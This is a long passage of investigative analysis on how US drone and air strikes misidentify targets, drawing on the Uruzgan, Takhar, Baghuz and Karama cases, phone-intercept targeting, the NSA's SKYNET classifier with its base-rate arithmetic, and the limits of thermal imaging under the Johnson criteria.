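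The instruction acknowledges that its method does not account for weapons that malfunction or for secondary explosions, such as those of a fuel tank or an ammunition store. Most importantly for drone strikes, the method also excludes "unknown transient" civilians, including pedestrians and people in passing cars. Staff should study the area's pattern of life to predict when crowds will gather, but the calculation does not include a passer-by who arrives after it is made.

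The imagery behind the estimate may also be old. Commands should use imagery from the previous 90 days, but a senior commander can extend that to 180 days if there is no indication of change. The instruction calls the estimates "perishable" and requires staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind their techniques for reducing the risk. It states that the estimation method should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. Some weapons, including aircraft cannon and small unguided rockets, need no formal estimate, though the legal duties still apply.

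A more basic problem is that the estimate assumes the identification is correct. It covers harm around the target, so passengers in a target vehicle are counted only if somebody has recognised them as civilians. In the April 2018 strike in Somalia, even a perfect calculation for a pickup on an empty road would have missed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter, because the strike cell thought it was looking at men. The 2015 edition made this dependence more explicit by rewording the first of the method's "five basic questions", which is about PID, to show that PID was not mainly the job of the analyst making the estimate.

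### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The best-documented failure of these final checks happened in southern Afghanistan, where a drone crew's descriptions led to an attack by helicopters. The attack was part of a counterinsurgency operation, not a counterterrorism strike of the kind the White House rules govern. An earlier edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), was then in force and had the same five levels of estimate.

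*Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) recounts an operation by US special forces and Afghan troops in the village of Khod. At 02:45 three Chinook helicopters took off for the operation from a remote American base in Uruzgan province. An AC-130 gunship escorted them, and a Predator drone flown from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was also watching the area.

Before dawn, aircrews noticed three vehicles about seven miles from the troops. The passengers came from poor villages in the neighbouring province of Daikundi. They included men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers and mechanics going to buy stock, and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. They looked to the Americans like a Taliban force trying to outflank the troops in Khod.

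Intercepted communications about insurgents gathering to attack made that reading more plausible. The gunship was also running out of fuel. At 05:31 its commander warned that he could stay at most five more minutes unless he received orders to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. After the gunship left, the ground commander relied heavily on the Predator crew to describe the convoy.

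The crew received reports from video analysts in Florida, whom they called screeners. When the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, the crew did not believe it. According to the transcript, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but slow to call out rifles.

The crew told the ground commander's air controller that the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew suggested an age of about 12 and settled on "adolescents". The controller said he would tell the ground commander, and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

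Within a short conversation, the description changed from possible children to adolescents, and then to adolescents who might be armed. Each person replaced an uncertain description with one that fitted the threat a little better. The people who guessed the age had resisted the original report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, concluded that the crew had left the ground commander believing that the vehicles held only armed insurgents.

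The crew accepted signs of a threat much more readily than signs of civilians. In transcript extracts published in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, they report a "possible weapon" and ask the listener to repeat back "possible rifle". They describe a brief scuffle among the passengers as "potential use of human shields" and "definite tactical movement". They also report that a man who had been praying picked up a weapon from the ground. CorpWatch, which investigates corporations and campaigns to hold them accountable, chose these extracts, but McHale's findings are consistent with them. He wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

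At about 8:45, more than three hours after the gunship's warning about fuel, the helicopters fired on the convoy. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the ground commander had ordered the attack based on the crew's reports and a flawed analysis by US commanders.

The survivors did not behave like fighters. In CorpWatch's extracts, one of the people watching remarked, "The thing is, nobody ran," and another thought that was weird. The observers could see no weapons on the men from the middle vehicle. Then someone noticed brightly coloured clothing and suggested that two or three of the survivors were women. Another recalled the earlier count, "They said 21 males, no females." They soon reported three women and two children who seemed to be trying to surrender.

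The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). CorpWatch reports 15 to 23 deaths, including two boys under five. McHale interviewed more than 50 witnesses and found no insurgents among the victims.

Poor video made it harder to find the women, and CorpWatch blames the failure mainly on that. But the screeners did see children on the same kind of feed that the crew was watching. The ground commander lacked an accurate account of what the screeners had seen and how unsure everyone was. McHale also blamed poorly functioning command posts, whose staff should have questioned the story. The US Air Force (2010) described the faults more broadly, as discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making among both ground and air units.

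The other checks could have done little to help. A list of protected buildings would not have flagged three vehicles on a road. The estimate of harm to bystanders would have been low as long as everyone in the convoy was counted as a fighter, and a lawyer given the same description would have made the same assumption. The helicopter crews were among those who could abort the strike, but they also relied on that description. Somebody needed to reopen the identification, but more than three hours of watching had made people surer of it.

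### How a claim of self-defence shortens the checks

The convoy was miles from Khod, but the Americans thought it was on its way to attack. Such a prediction matters because a threat to friendly troops can remove several of the checks. Soldiers under fire can't wait while an analyst works through five levels of calculation. The Joint Chiefs' instruction therefore leaves a commander's right of self-defence intact, provided the force used is no more than necessary to respond decisively to a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent".

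In Syria, a unit ordinarily had to watch a target for a certain time, look for civilians and find evidence of enemy activity. It then needed approval from a "target engagement authority", a commander who might have a lawyer sitting beside them. Dave Philipps, a New York Times reporter, described this procedure on Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. He said a unit could skip these steps if American or allied forces were about to die.

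The remaining check is a judgement about intent, usually made by people who are close to the fighting or speaking to those who are. When gunmen are firing at a patrol, that judgement may be easy, and fast approval can save lives. The case for fast approval weakens as the threat becomes more distant. A man loading a truck far behind the front may eventually help to kill someone, but there is time to find out who he is.

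Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell, applied the exception very broadly, according to Philipps and his colleagues. It chose targets in the war against the Islamic State from 2014 to 2019. Its staff of perhaps 20, mainly from the Army's Delta Force, worked in offices in Iraq and later Syria, watching video from up to a dozen drones at a time. Philipps estimated that the cell launched 80 to 90 per cent of the strikes, although he had no exact count. Authority to order a strike could rest with the senior enlisted soldier on duty, according to The Week's summary of the newspaper's investigation.

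Members of the cell thought commanders told them "no" or "wait" too often. They began to label the vast majority of their strikes as self-defence, including attacks far behind the front lines on people with only weak links to the group's supplies. Members typically served for about three months. People who worked with them told Philipps that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters, perhaps because a new team was learning on the job.

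One of the strikes he described took place in March 2017 at Karama, a farming village near the Euphrates. The cell had told its drone crew that it wanted to "go Winchester", military slang for using up all of an aircraft's weapons. Before dawn, the crew and analysts watched a building that the cell believed was a command centre. They saw no movement, and the drone's sensors picked up no enemy radios or phones. The team wanted to wait a couple of hours, but the cell ordered them to drop a 500-pound bomb.

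Women and children stumbled out of the smoke, some bleeding. The team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported it at once. When the newspaper later gave US Central Command the date, the place and the team involved, the command replied that no such strike had happened. However the cell classified this attack, it refused to wait the two hours that the ordinary check would have taken.

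Others did try to stop strikes. Some pilots refused to drop their weapons, which could at least hold back their own bombs. Analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure phone, but they could only object because the cell was in charge. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), The New York Times also reported that cell members had turned drone cameras away before some strikes landed, which would have left reviewers with less to examine.

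These accounts come largely from anonymous people who disliked what they saw, and senior special operations officers denied any pattern of reckless strikes. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties whom the Pentagon had hired to review the campaign, offers some independent support. He found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year and was about ten times as high as in similar operations in Afghanistan. The two wars differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the cell caused, but Lewis could not explain a rate that high.

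Some people told Philipps that the aggressive approach had shortened a brutal occupation, and that a slower, more careful campaign might have left more people to suffer under the Islamic State. That could be true, but it is an argument for openly giving commanders looser rules, not for calling a strike self-defence when nobody was under attack.

On 18 March 2019, an American F-15 bombed a crowd beside the river at Baghuz, the Islamic State's last foothold in Syria. It then returned and dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on people trying to get away. The special operations force that called in the strike had relied partly on its Syrian allies' assurances that there were no civilians in the area, and its drone video showed none. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar could see women and children on sharper video from another drone, but they did not know that an attack was coming, so they could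 not call for an abort. One analyst typed into the group chat that they had just killed 50 women and children.

About 80 people died. The military classified 16 as fighters and four as civilians, and left around 60 in neither group. Military lawyers told Philipps that anyone observers cannot positively identify as an enemy counts as a civilian. On that reading, the military should have counted the 60 as civilians too.

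Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, told colleagues to preserve the evidence and asked criminal investigators to look into a possible war crime. Philipps said the investigators declined, explaining in effect that they took up such cases only when there was a lot of public attention. The military did not acknowledge the strike until the newspaper presented its findings in 2021.

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, assigned a four-star general, Michael Garrett, to review the Baghuz case. Garrett concluded in 2022 that the ground commander had not broken the law of war and had lacked information that emerged later. The Baghuz inquiry and a separate review of the battle for Raqqa led to a 52-page Pentagon instruction in December 2023 on preventing and responding to civilian harm, according to Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023).

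## Phone intercepts and the identification of a person

In Uruzgan the drone crew misjudged people it could see. A strike on a named person can go wrong much earlier, when analysts attach the name to somebody else's phone. The strike will then target the wrong man even if everyone afterwards does their work well, finding the phone, following the man who carries it for weeks and hitting the car he is in.

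### From a phone to a person

A mobile network tracks SIM cards and handsets, not the people using them. Each SIM card stores a subscriber's identity and is linked to a phone number, and each handset has its own serial number. The network records the two numbers in each call, the time, the length and the mast that carried it. These records, known as metadata, show which phones were in touch but not what anyone said. An agency that also records the conversation has the speakers' voices and sometimes names.

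Analysts must make several inferences to get from a phone to a person in a car. They begin by linking a number to a name. The link may come from a prisoner, an informer, a captured address book, a foreign intelligence service or a caller who introduces himself. A prisoner may lie or guess, two men may share a name, and one man may use several names. The SIM card may be unregistered, or may have been registered by a cousin or a shopkeeper.

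The link between a phone and a person can also become outdated. People lend and sell phones and move SIM cards between handsets, and a man who suspects he is being tracked has good reason to give his phone away. Once a SIM card and a handset are separated, analysts tracking the card will be watching a different person from those tracking the handset. The network's records may look much the same whoever is holding the phone. A change in calling habits can reveal a new user, but analysts can also attribute it to their target being careful.

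Analysts then have to locate the phone. The mast that handles a call narrows the search to an area, which is usually small in a city and much larger in open country. Aircraft with the right receivers can locate the phone more precisely, though some error remains. An error of 50 metres may still leave only one possible car on an empty road, but it could take in a dozen houses in a village.

Finally, analysts assume that whoever is at that spot is the person they named. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, warned against this in an interview for The Intercept's *Firing Blind*. An agency needs other evidence that the person is there, he said, "because what you really intercepted was the phone". He also thought intercepts were easy to fake. For example, a wanted man in Somalia could put Europe and the United States on alert for nothing by saying on the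 phone that "the wedding" was a day away.

The later steps in this process do not test the earlier ones, so an accurate location does not correct a wrong name. Analysts can compare the phone's movements with those of a person on video, but a match links the phone to that person without confirming the person's name. In the cases The Intercept describes, part of the check after a strike was whether it had eliminated the target's phone. A dead phone is good evidence that the missile hit the phone, but it does not show who was carrying it.

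### Thin evidence in Yemen and Somalia

*Firing Blind* (Maass and Currier, 2015), which draws on a leaked Pentagon study of JSOC's campaign in 2011 and 2012, reports that signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence on targets in Yemen and Somalia. Much of this signals intelligence came from foreign governments. The rest of the intelligence on targets came from human sources, most of them the CIA's. Analysts used intercepts to discover new targets, to find them again, to confirm that they had the right person and to estimate the harm to civilians.

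The study rated intercepts below what soldiers learn by questioning prisoners and searching captured papers, phones and computers. It also described the military's ability to collect intercepts in the region as "poor" and "limited". Analysts received about 8,900 reports of mobile phone data a month in Afghanistan, compared with 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. The war in Afghanistan was far bigger, so these totals don't show how much evidence there was per target. But an analyst in Yemen had fewer chances to notice that someone else had started using a phone number.

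Surveillance had gaps, partly because of distance. Many targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the American base in Djibouti, and some in Somalia were more than 1,000 kilometres away, so aircraft could spend half their flying time getting there and back. Keeping three continuous patrols over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day. Most of the aircraft could not collect data on the numbers that phones dialled. Before a strike, commanders also massed several aircraft over one target, which interrupted the surveillance of others. The study called these gaps "blinks", during which a phone could pass unseen from one person to another.

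Strikes worsened the shortage of intelligence because there was usually nobody on the ground afterwards to collect the dead man's phone or question his companions. That evidence would have helped analysts find the next target, and it would have been the best test of whether they had identified the right person.

A foreign government that supplies intercepts may also have its own reasons for wanting someone dead. In a 2014 report, John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon official, asked how American officials could be sure that a host government was not using the United States against its domestic opponents. A government can mislead by withholding information as well. In 2011 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had killed a local governor because the Yemenis had not told them he would be at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played,"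 one said. The Yemeni government disputed this account.

The study may have exaggerated the military's shortages, because it supported the military's case for more bases, more drones and better eavesdropping equipment. When it circulated in 2013, the Obama administration was talking about moving most drone strikes from the CIA to the Pentagon. The study is less likely to have exaggerated the risk of killing the wrong people, which it barely discussed. It treated poor intelligence mainly as a reason why so few strikes succeeded.

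Mistaken identity was a serious problem even where intelligence was plentiful. The Intercept cites a paper by Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, which attributed 70 per cent of collateral damage cases in Iraq and Afghanistan to failed identification. That figure covers every kind of misidentification, including mistakes made from video. The Pentagon study's figures cover 2011 and 2012 and may not describe current operations.

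### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The analysts in Yemen and Somalia usually started with a person and looked for his phone. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, also tried the reverse, using suspicious phone use to find people it had never heard of. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides, describes this experiment. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in May 2015.

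NSA analysts wanted to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They started with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that they attributed to known couriers. They then searched about 55 million phone identities (one person can have several) that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each identity, they calculated 80 features from its metadata, such as how many masts it had used (a rough measure of travel) and how many calls it received on an average day.

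Their first method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. It worked badly. A random forest, a common machine-learning technique, worked better. The computer builds many decision trees, each of which sorts phones using a series of questions about their features, and combines the results into a score. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, so one tree's errors have less effect on the score.

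To test a method, the analysts left out one of the seven courier phones, trained the computer on the other six and checked whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 phones picked at random. They assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. They then set the passing score so that the method would miss half of the couriers, and measured the false-alarm rate, the share of random phones that passed. It was at least 20 per cent with the averaging method and 0.18 per cent with the random forest.

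That sounds excellent, and would be if couriers were common. But almost nobody in Pakistan is an al-Qaeda courier, so nearly all of the 55 million phones are potential false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* did the multiplication:

*55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000*

At that passing score, the method would wrongly flag about 99,000 people, if each phone stands for one person. Even if 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is a generous assumption, the method would find only 500 of them along with the 99,000 false matches, so about one flagged phone in 200 would be a courier's. It would therefore be a very large mistake to read the 0.18 per cent as meaning that a flagged person was 99.82 per cent certain to be a courier. The same arithmetic applies to any software that searches a whole population for something rare.

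The analysts later improved the result by adding training data. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 phones across the country. If there were 1,000 real couriers, about one flagged phone in ten would now be a courier's. That is a great improvement and could help in deciding whom to investigate, but it is far from certain identification of a particular person.

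Even these rates rest on very few phones. Half of the seven courier phones is three or four, and a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent on 100,000 phones is eight phones, so one false alarm more or fewer changes the national estimate by 550. The extra training data also slightly worsened a score based on how near the top of the list the hidden courier phones came, from about 1/10 to 1/14. The analysts had picked the extra numbers partly for their unusual travel, which built in the assumption that couriers travel in unusual ways.

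The NSA analysts looked at the top of the list and did not treat every phone above the passing score as a find. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was monitoring them. A random choice would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". It is fair evidence that the method could pick out phones of interest to the agency. But the agency monitors people for many reasons, and someone on its list is not necessarily a courier. It also isn't clear from the slides whether the 21 included numbers used to train the method.

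The slide attributes the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore to "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", whom it describes as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". It gives no evidence for either membership. A reporter who covers militant groups has ordinary reasons to travel and make calls much as a courier does. The "PROB", evidently short for "probably", suggests that even the link between the phone and his name was uncertain.

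No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output led directly to a strike. The slides are about finding people to monitor and never mention strikes. None of the descriptions of strike "signatures" that ProPublica collected from officials mentions a score based on phone metadata. Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) concedes that the slides leave open whether the software was meant to assist human judgement or replace it. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* challenged the Ars Technica headline. A high score could have led to surveillance, and surveillance to an attack, but nobody has documented such a case. The public record also does not show whether the agency refined the method or dropped it.

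Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it had trained the software, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Yet he told SC Magazine that the random forest itself is a good algorithm. These remarks can both be right, because even a good algorithm trained on a handful of couriers may learn mostly what is peculiar to them.

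### Takhar, 2 September 2010

American special forces mistook one man for another in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan, without using a classifier. An air strike there killed people travelling to election rallies. The strike is not known to have involved a drone. The New York Times reported that NATO jets dropped the bombs, while the military referred to an "air weapons team". The case still shows unusually clearly how a phone can be linked to the wrong name, because an outside researcher was able to question both sides.

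That researcher was Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation in Kabul. Her report, *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), draws on interviews with survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit that carried out the strike.

The unit told her that its search had begun with a prisoner in American custody. His information led it to his relative Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar, or second in command of the insurgents' parallel government there. By monitoring mobile phones, analysts mapped a network around Amin that linked the Taliban with the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, another militant group. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul. According to the passages of Clark's report in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), the analysts came to believe that someone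 had passed the SIM card for that number to Amin, and that he had started using it and calling himself Zabet Amanullah.

Zabet Amanullah was a real person, and the phone was his. He had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001. He had also been a human rights worker and survived three periods of imprisonment and torture. By 2010 he was living in Kabul and helping his nephew, Abdul Wahab Khorasani, run for parliament.

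After that, innocent facts could seem to confirm the mistake. When the man on the phone gave his own name, the analysts took it for an alias. Calls to people in Takhar would also fit, because a deputy governor of Takhar would make them. The unit had plenty of time to discover the error, since the military later said it had tracked its target for nearly six months. Phone data was also far more plentiful in Afghanistan than in Yemen or Somalia. But more data from the same phone would not have helped. The analysts needed to find out who Zabet Amanullah was, and they did no background check. *The Takhar Case* (Clark, 2014) describes him as famous in the province, well known in the presidential palace and visible in local coverage of the campaign.

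Amin later said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the attack, and that Amanullah had talked about the election. If the analysts had intercepted that call and compared the two speakers, they would have had good evidence that Amin and Amanullah were different men. It isn't publicly known whether they intercepted it.

On the morning of 2 September, Amanullah and other campaigners were driving through Rustaq district in a convoy of six vehicles. The strike hit the car he was in. Clark concluded that it killed him and nine other campaigners, all of them civilians. Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) gives eight dead. Khorasani was wounded and spoke to journalists from his hospital bed. Habib Rahman lost two brothers, two uncles and his father-in-law, Amanullah.

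ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that the strike had killed or injured eight to 12 insurgents. Its statement, which a Dutch-language blog reprinted in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), added that observers had "positively identified" several passengers carrying weapons. It also admitted that no ground force had been able to go to the scene immediately, so the people who made this first public count had not examined the bodies.

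Ten days later, a team from ISAF and two Afghan ministries reported its findings in ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010). The team could not rule out civilian casualties, but its leader, the Italian brigadier general Luigi Scollo, was "very confident" that the strike had killed the intended man. He called it "selective, surgical and legitimate", and said the open question was why a candidate or election official had been travelling with a known terrorist. The team had reviewed the weapons video and seen no campaign material on the outside of the car.

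All of this is consistent with Clark's account. The strike hit only one of the six vehicles, very probably the one the unit was tracking, but the aircrew's accuracy does not show whose phone was inside. If the passenger was the candidate's uncle and agent, Scollo's question about the candidate had a simple answer.

When Clark told the special forces that they had merged two men into one, they replied that the technical evidence was irrefutable. Pressed about the real Zabet Amanullah, they said that they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones". This accurately described their method, but as a defence it assumes the point in dispute, because the law does not allow anyone to kill a man for owning a particular phone.

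The military gave a fuller answer after Clark published her report in May 2011. In the New York Times article *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO’s Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, a NATO spokesman, said that "multiple forms of intelligence" showed that the right man had died. He mentioned confirmation from a family member and further intelligence that Amin had been a shadow governor. If the relative had identified the man in the car, that would be serious evidence, but the published account does not make clear what the relative confirmed. Amin's position in the Taliban was never in dispute, as Clark agreed that he was the deputy shadow governor but said he was still alive.

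Michael Semple, an Afghanistan specialist at Harvard University, had found Amin in Pakistan and interviewed him. Clark had obtained details of Amin's life from the special forces themselves, which could help test whether the man was an impostor or an insurgent with reasons to lie. In a reply quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), she says she checked these details against what Amin said and against two other independent sources. She also set out separate biographies of the two men. Clark's case is much stronger on the public evidence, though the military may hold secret evidence that it cannot release.

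The error went beyond misidentifying Amanullah, because nine other men died with him. According to Clark, the unit assumed that everyone travelling with him was one of Amin's fighters. The guns that observers reported would have seemed to confirm this, although men travelling with a candidate in wartime might carry guns for protection. Her report asked American military lawyers to clarify whether being close to a man on the target list was enough for a presumed civilian to be presumed a combatant. Without that presumption, the unit would have needed evidence about each of the nine men, which it could not have got from a phone that belonged to none of them.

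In August 2013 Rahman's lawyers asked the High Court in London to review whether a British police agency had helped to compile the American-led target list. They accepted that they did not know whether British information had contributed to this strike. The agency denied any role in the list. In November the judge ruled that there was too little evidence to proceed, so he did not have to decide whose phone it was.

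## Video and thermal imaging, and what they can show

Crews and analysts depend on the drone's cameras to learn about the other people in a car, because an intercepted phone signal gives no information about them. The cameras show how many people are there, where they go and roughly what they do. A colour camera can show this by day. At night, crews and analysts rely on thermal imaging, which works in complete darkness but loses most of the details that distinguish one person from another.

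### How a thermal camera forms a picture

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and warmer objects give off more. A thermal camera's lens focuses this radiation onto a grid of detectors. Each detector measures the amount that reaches it, and electronics turn the measurement into the brightness of one pixel. The picture is in shades of grey, and the operator can choose whether hot things appear white or black. A person stands out because skin and clothing are warmer than the ground, or cooler than it on a hot afternoon.

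How an object looks in a thermal image depends on its material as well as its temperature. Polished metal emits much less infrared than painted metal and reflects the cold sky, so it can look cold when it is warm. Two things that differ only in colour, such as a red scarf and a green one, look the same. A logo printed on a car roof soon reaches the temperature of the paint around it, so it disappears unless the ink emits heat differently from the paint. Most flags, badges and painted signs disappear too.

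Roofs and walls block thermal radiation, so a thermal camera can't show how many people are inside a house. Ordinary window glass also blocks most of it, so passengers in a closed car may be invisible even from the side. Faces are hard to make out with any drone camera because it looks down from far away. Facial recognition needs a camera at about eye level, according to CorpWatch.

Thermal contrast drops around dawn and dusk, when the ground and the objects on it pass through similar temperatures. Thick cloud blocks both thermal and daylight cameras, and fog, rain, dust and humid air weaken the image. A crew can sometimes fly below the cloud, but people on the ground may then hear the aircraft.

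### How much detail is enough

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's laboratories at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, proposed a way to predict what an observer could make out through a night-vision device. He showed people scale models of military targets and had them look at patterns of dark and light bars with the same contrast. He then compared how well they could make out a target with how fine a pattern they could see. One dark bar and one light bar make a cycle, which takes up at least two pixels in a digital picture. The more cycles of the finest visible pattern that fit across the target's narrower dimension, the more an observer could tell about the target.

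His results became known as the Johnson criteria. Each figure is the number of cycles at which observers succeed half the time. The distances in the last column are for the illustrative camera described below and a person 0.75 metres wide.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles needed | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | About 1 | 27 km |
| Recognition | What class of object it is, such as a person or a vehicle | About 4 | 6.9 km |
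| Identification | What type within that class, such as one model of tank | About 6.4 | 4.3 km |

Suppose a camera has a field of view half a degree wide and a picture 640 pixels across, and the target is 5 kilometres away. The calculation is:

*width of the scene = 5,000 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 43.6 m*

*width of one pixel = 43.6 m ÷ 640 ≈ 6.8 cm*

*pixels across the person = 0.75 m ÷ 0.068 m ≈ 11, or 5.5 cycles*

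That is enough for recognition but not for identification. Army engineers later fitted a curve to give the chance of success at other levels of detail:

*P = rᴱ ÷ (1 + rᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r*

Here *r* is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent chance. At 5.5 cycles, the chance is about 76 per cent for recognition and about 38 per cent for identification. These figures apply to clear air and a steady picture. Haze would normally limit the range to far less than the 27 kilometres in the table.

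In Johnson's sense, "identification" means establishing the type of an object. It does not mean knowing who a person is, whose side he is on or what he intends, and it differs from positive identification, which is the certainty that someone is a lawful target. A camera could meet Johnson's standard for identification at every distance and still leave a commander unable to tell whether an armed man was an insurgent or a night watchman.

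Small objects are even harder to identify. In the example, a rifle a metre long would be about 15 pixels long but only about one pixel thick. A shovel, a walking stick or the strap of a bag could look much the same. CorpWatch quotes Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst, as asking "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?" She wrote in 2013 that the video was usually not clear enough to show that someone was carrying a weapon, even on a cloudless day.

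In the 2000s the Army's night-vision laboratory replaced the Johnson criteria in its models with the Targeting Task Performance metric. Johnson's method depends on the finest bars an observer can make out. The newer metric adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds what the eye needs, across coarse and fine detail, and gives better predictions for digital pictures. Engineers still use Johnson's figures for quick estimates.

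Analysts rate drone footage on a separate scale, V-NIIRS, on which a higher number means more visible detail. According to CorpWatch, a rating of 6 is enough to find a person standing alone, and 7 to follow someone through a crowded market. Telling a man from a woman or child takes 8, and following someone who is firing an assault rifle takes 8.5. The cameras on the first Predators rated only 5. By the middle of the 2010s the Air Force had mostly replaced them with better ones, including high-definition models, so the early ratings don't indicate what a crew sees today. But the order of difficulty is unlikely to have changed, so a crew that can easily follow a person may still be unable to tell whether that person is a man.

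### The narrow view and the gaps

Zooming in gives the operator more detail but cuts out the surroundings. With a half-degree field of view, the camera in the example covers a strip less than 44 metres wide. At five degrees the strip would be ten times as wide, but each pixel would cover 68 centimetres and a person would appear as a single dot. Crews call the zoomed-in view a "soda straw". Someone watching a car in this view will not see a child walking towards it from the next street.

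According to CorpWatch, early Predators could send between one and three megabits a second by satellite, and Reapers no more than ten, so the video had to be compressed and lost more detail before it reached the crew. The distance also delays the video. The usual communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to get there and back down. An operator who moves the camera waits at least half a second to see the result, because the command and the new picture each make the trip. Compression and relay stations add to the delay. It matters little when the crew is watching a house, but a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers eight metres in half a second.

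Records of earlier flights also have gaps. To build a pattern of life, analysts compare video from many days and several crews, so they need to know exactly where each camera was pointing. In March 2013 a Pentagon agency examined a week of data from 80 surveillance aircraft, many of them drones, and found that only about two in three had supplied any location data. Even good data could be wrong by up to 20 metres unless a skilled operator corrected it. In a dense village, an error that large could lead analysts to link a visitor to the wrong house.

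Gaps in coverage, called "blinks" in the leaked Pentagon study, are a problem for video too, because analysts have to assume that the car or person they find afterwards is the one they lost.

### How observers read behaviour

Video shows movement well. Analysts can see people gather, separate, load a vehicle, lie down or run, and they infer from this what the people are doing. The inference usually depends on information that isn't in the video. Men standing around a parked truck at night may be fighters, smugglers or travellers with a flat tyre, and an analyst who has just heard of an ambush nearby will favour the idea that they are fighters.

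In April 2011 a Predator was supporting US Marines in a battle with the Taliban. Commanders saw muzzle flashes, assumed the people firing were the enemy and ordered a missile strike. It killed two Americans, Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, who were in full battle uniform. Smith's father later watched the video and told the Los Angeles Times that he could see only "three blobs in really dark shadows". The video showed that people were shooting, but not which side they were on. CorpWatch reports that when US border officials can't tell their own officers from other people on a drone's video, they radio the officers and ask them to wave their arms.

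The words analysts use can hide how much they have inferred. "Military-aged male", a standard term in American crews' reports, sounds like an observation but combines a judgement about sex, a guess about age and a suggestion of fighting. Only the first two could come from the video, and at low resolution even those are doubtful. An approver who reads "three military-aged males" cannot see the doubt that would be clear from "three people, probably adults, one perhaps a woman". Being a man of 25 does not make anyone a lawful target, but the label puts a farmer and a gunman in the same category, and later reports can count everyone so labelled as a fighter. In Uruzgan, the crew's count of 21 such men helped to persuade the ground commander that the convoy was hostile.

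People may also report things in video that aren't there. In a 1960s study for the aircraft maker Grumman, Pierre Sprey found that observers watching aerial video reported up to five times as many false objects as observers using their own eyes. Modern screens are far better, so that number is not a fair estimate for current drone crews, but the study suggests that false sightings are a risk as well as missed objects.

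A strong argument in favour of drones is that they give people more time to study a target. A jet pilot may have only a few minutes of fuel to spare over the target and has to look while flying the aircraft. A drone can stay overhead for most of a day while a team watches the screen from safety. If they are unsure about a shape, they can view it from another angle, compare its size with the people beside it, or wait for daylight and switch to the colour camera. They may also have time to stop a strike when a faster aircraft might already have dropped its bomb. An Air Force lieutenant told the Virginian-Pilot that analysts can call for a strike to stop if, for example, they see a child come out of a building.

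Waiting helps only if later looks can reveal something new. Suppose an observer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a child at any one look. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing the child three times in a row is less than 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the child is asleep in the back of a car, the chance stays close to 100 per cent however long the crew waits, because the car hides her every time. Waiting doesn't help either if the observers made up their minds early and interpret everything afterwards to fit.

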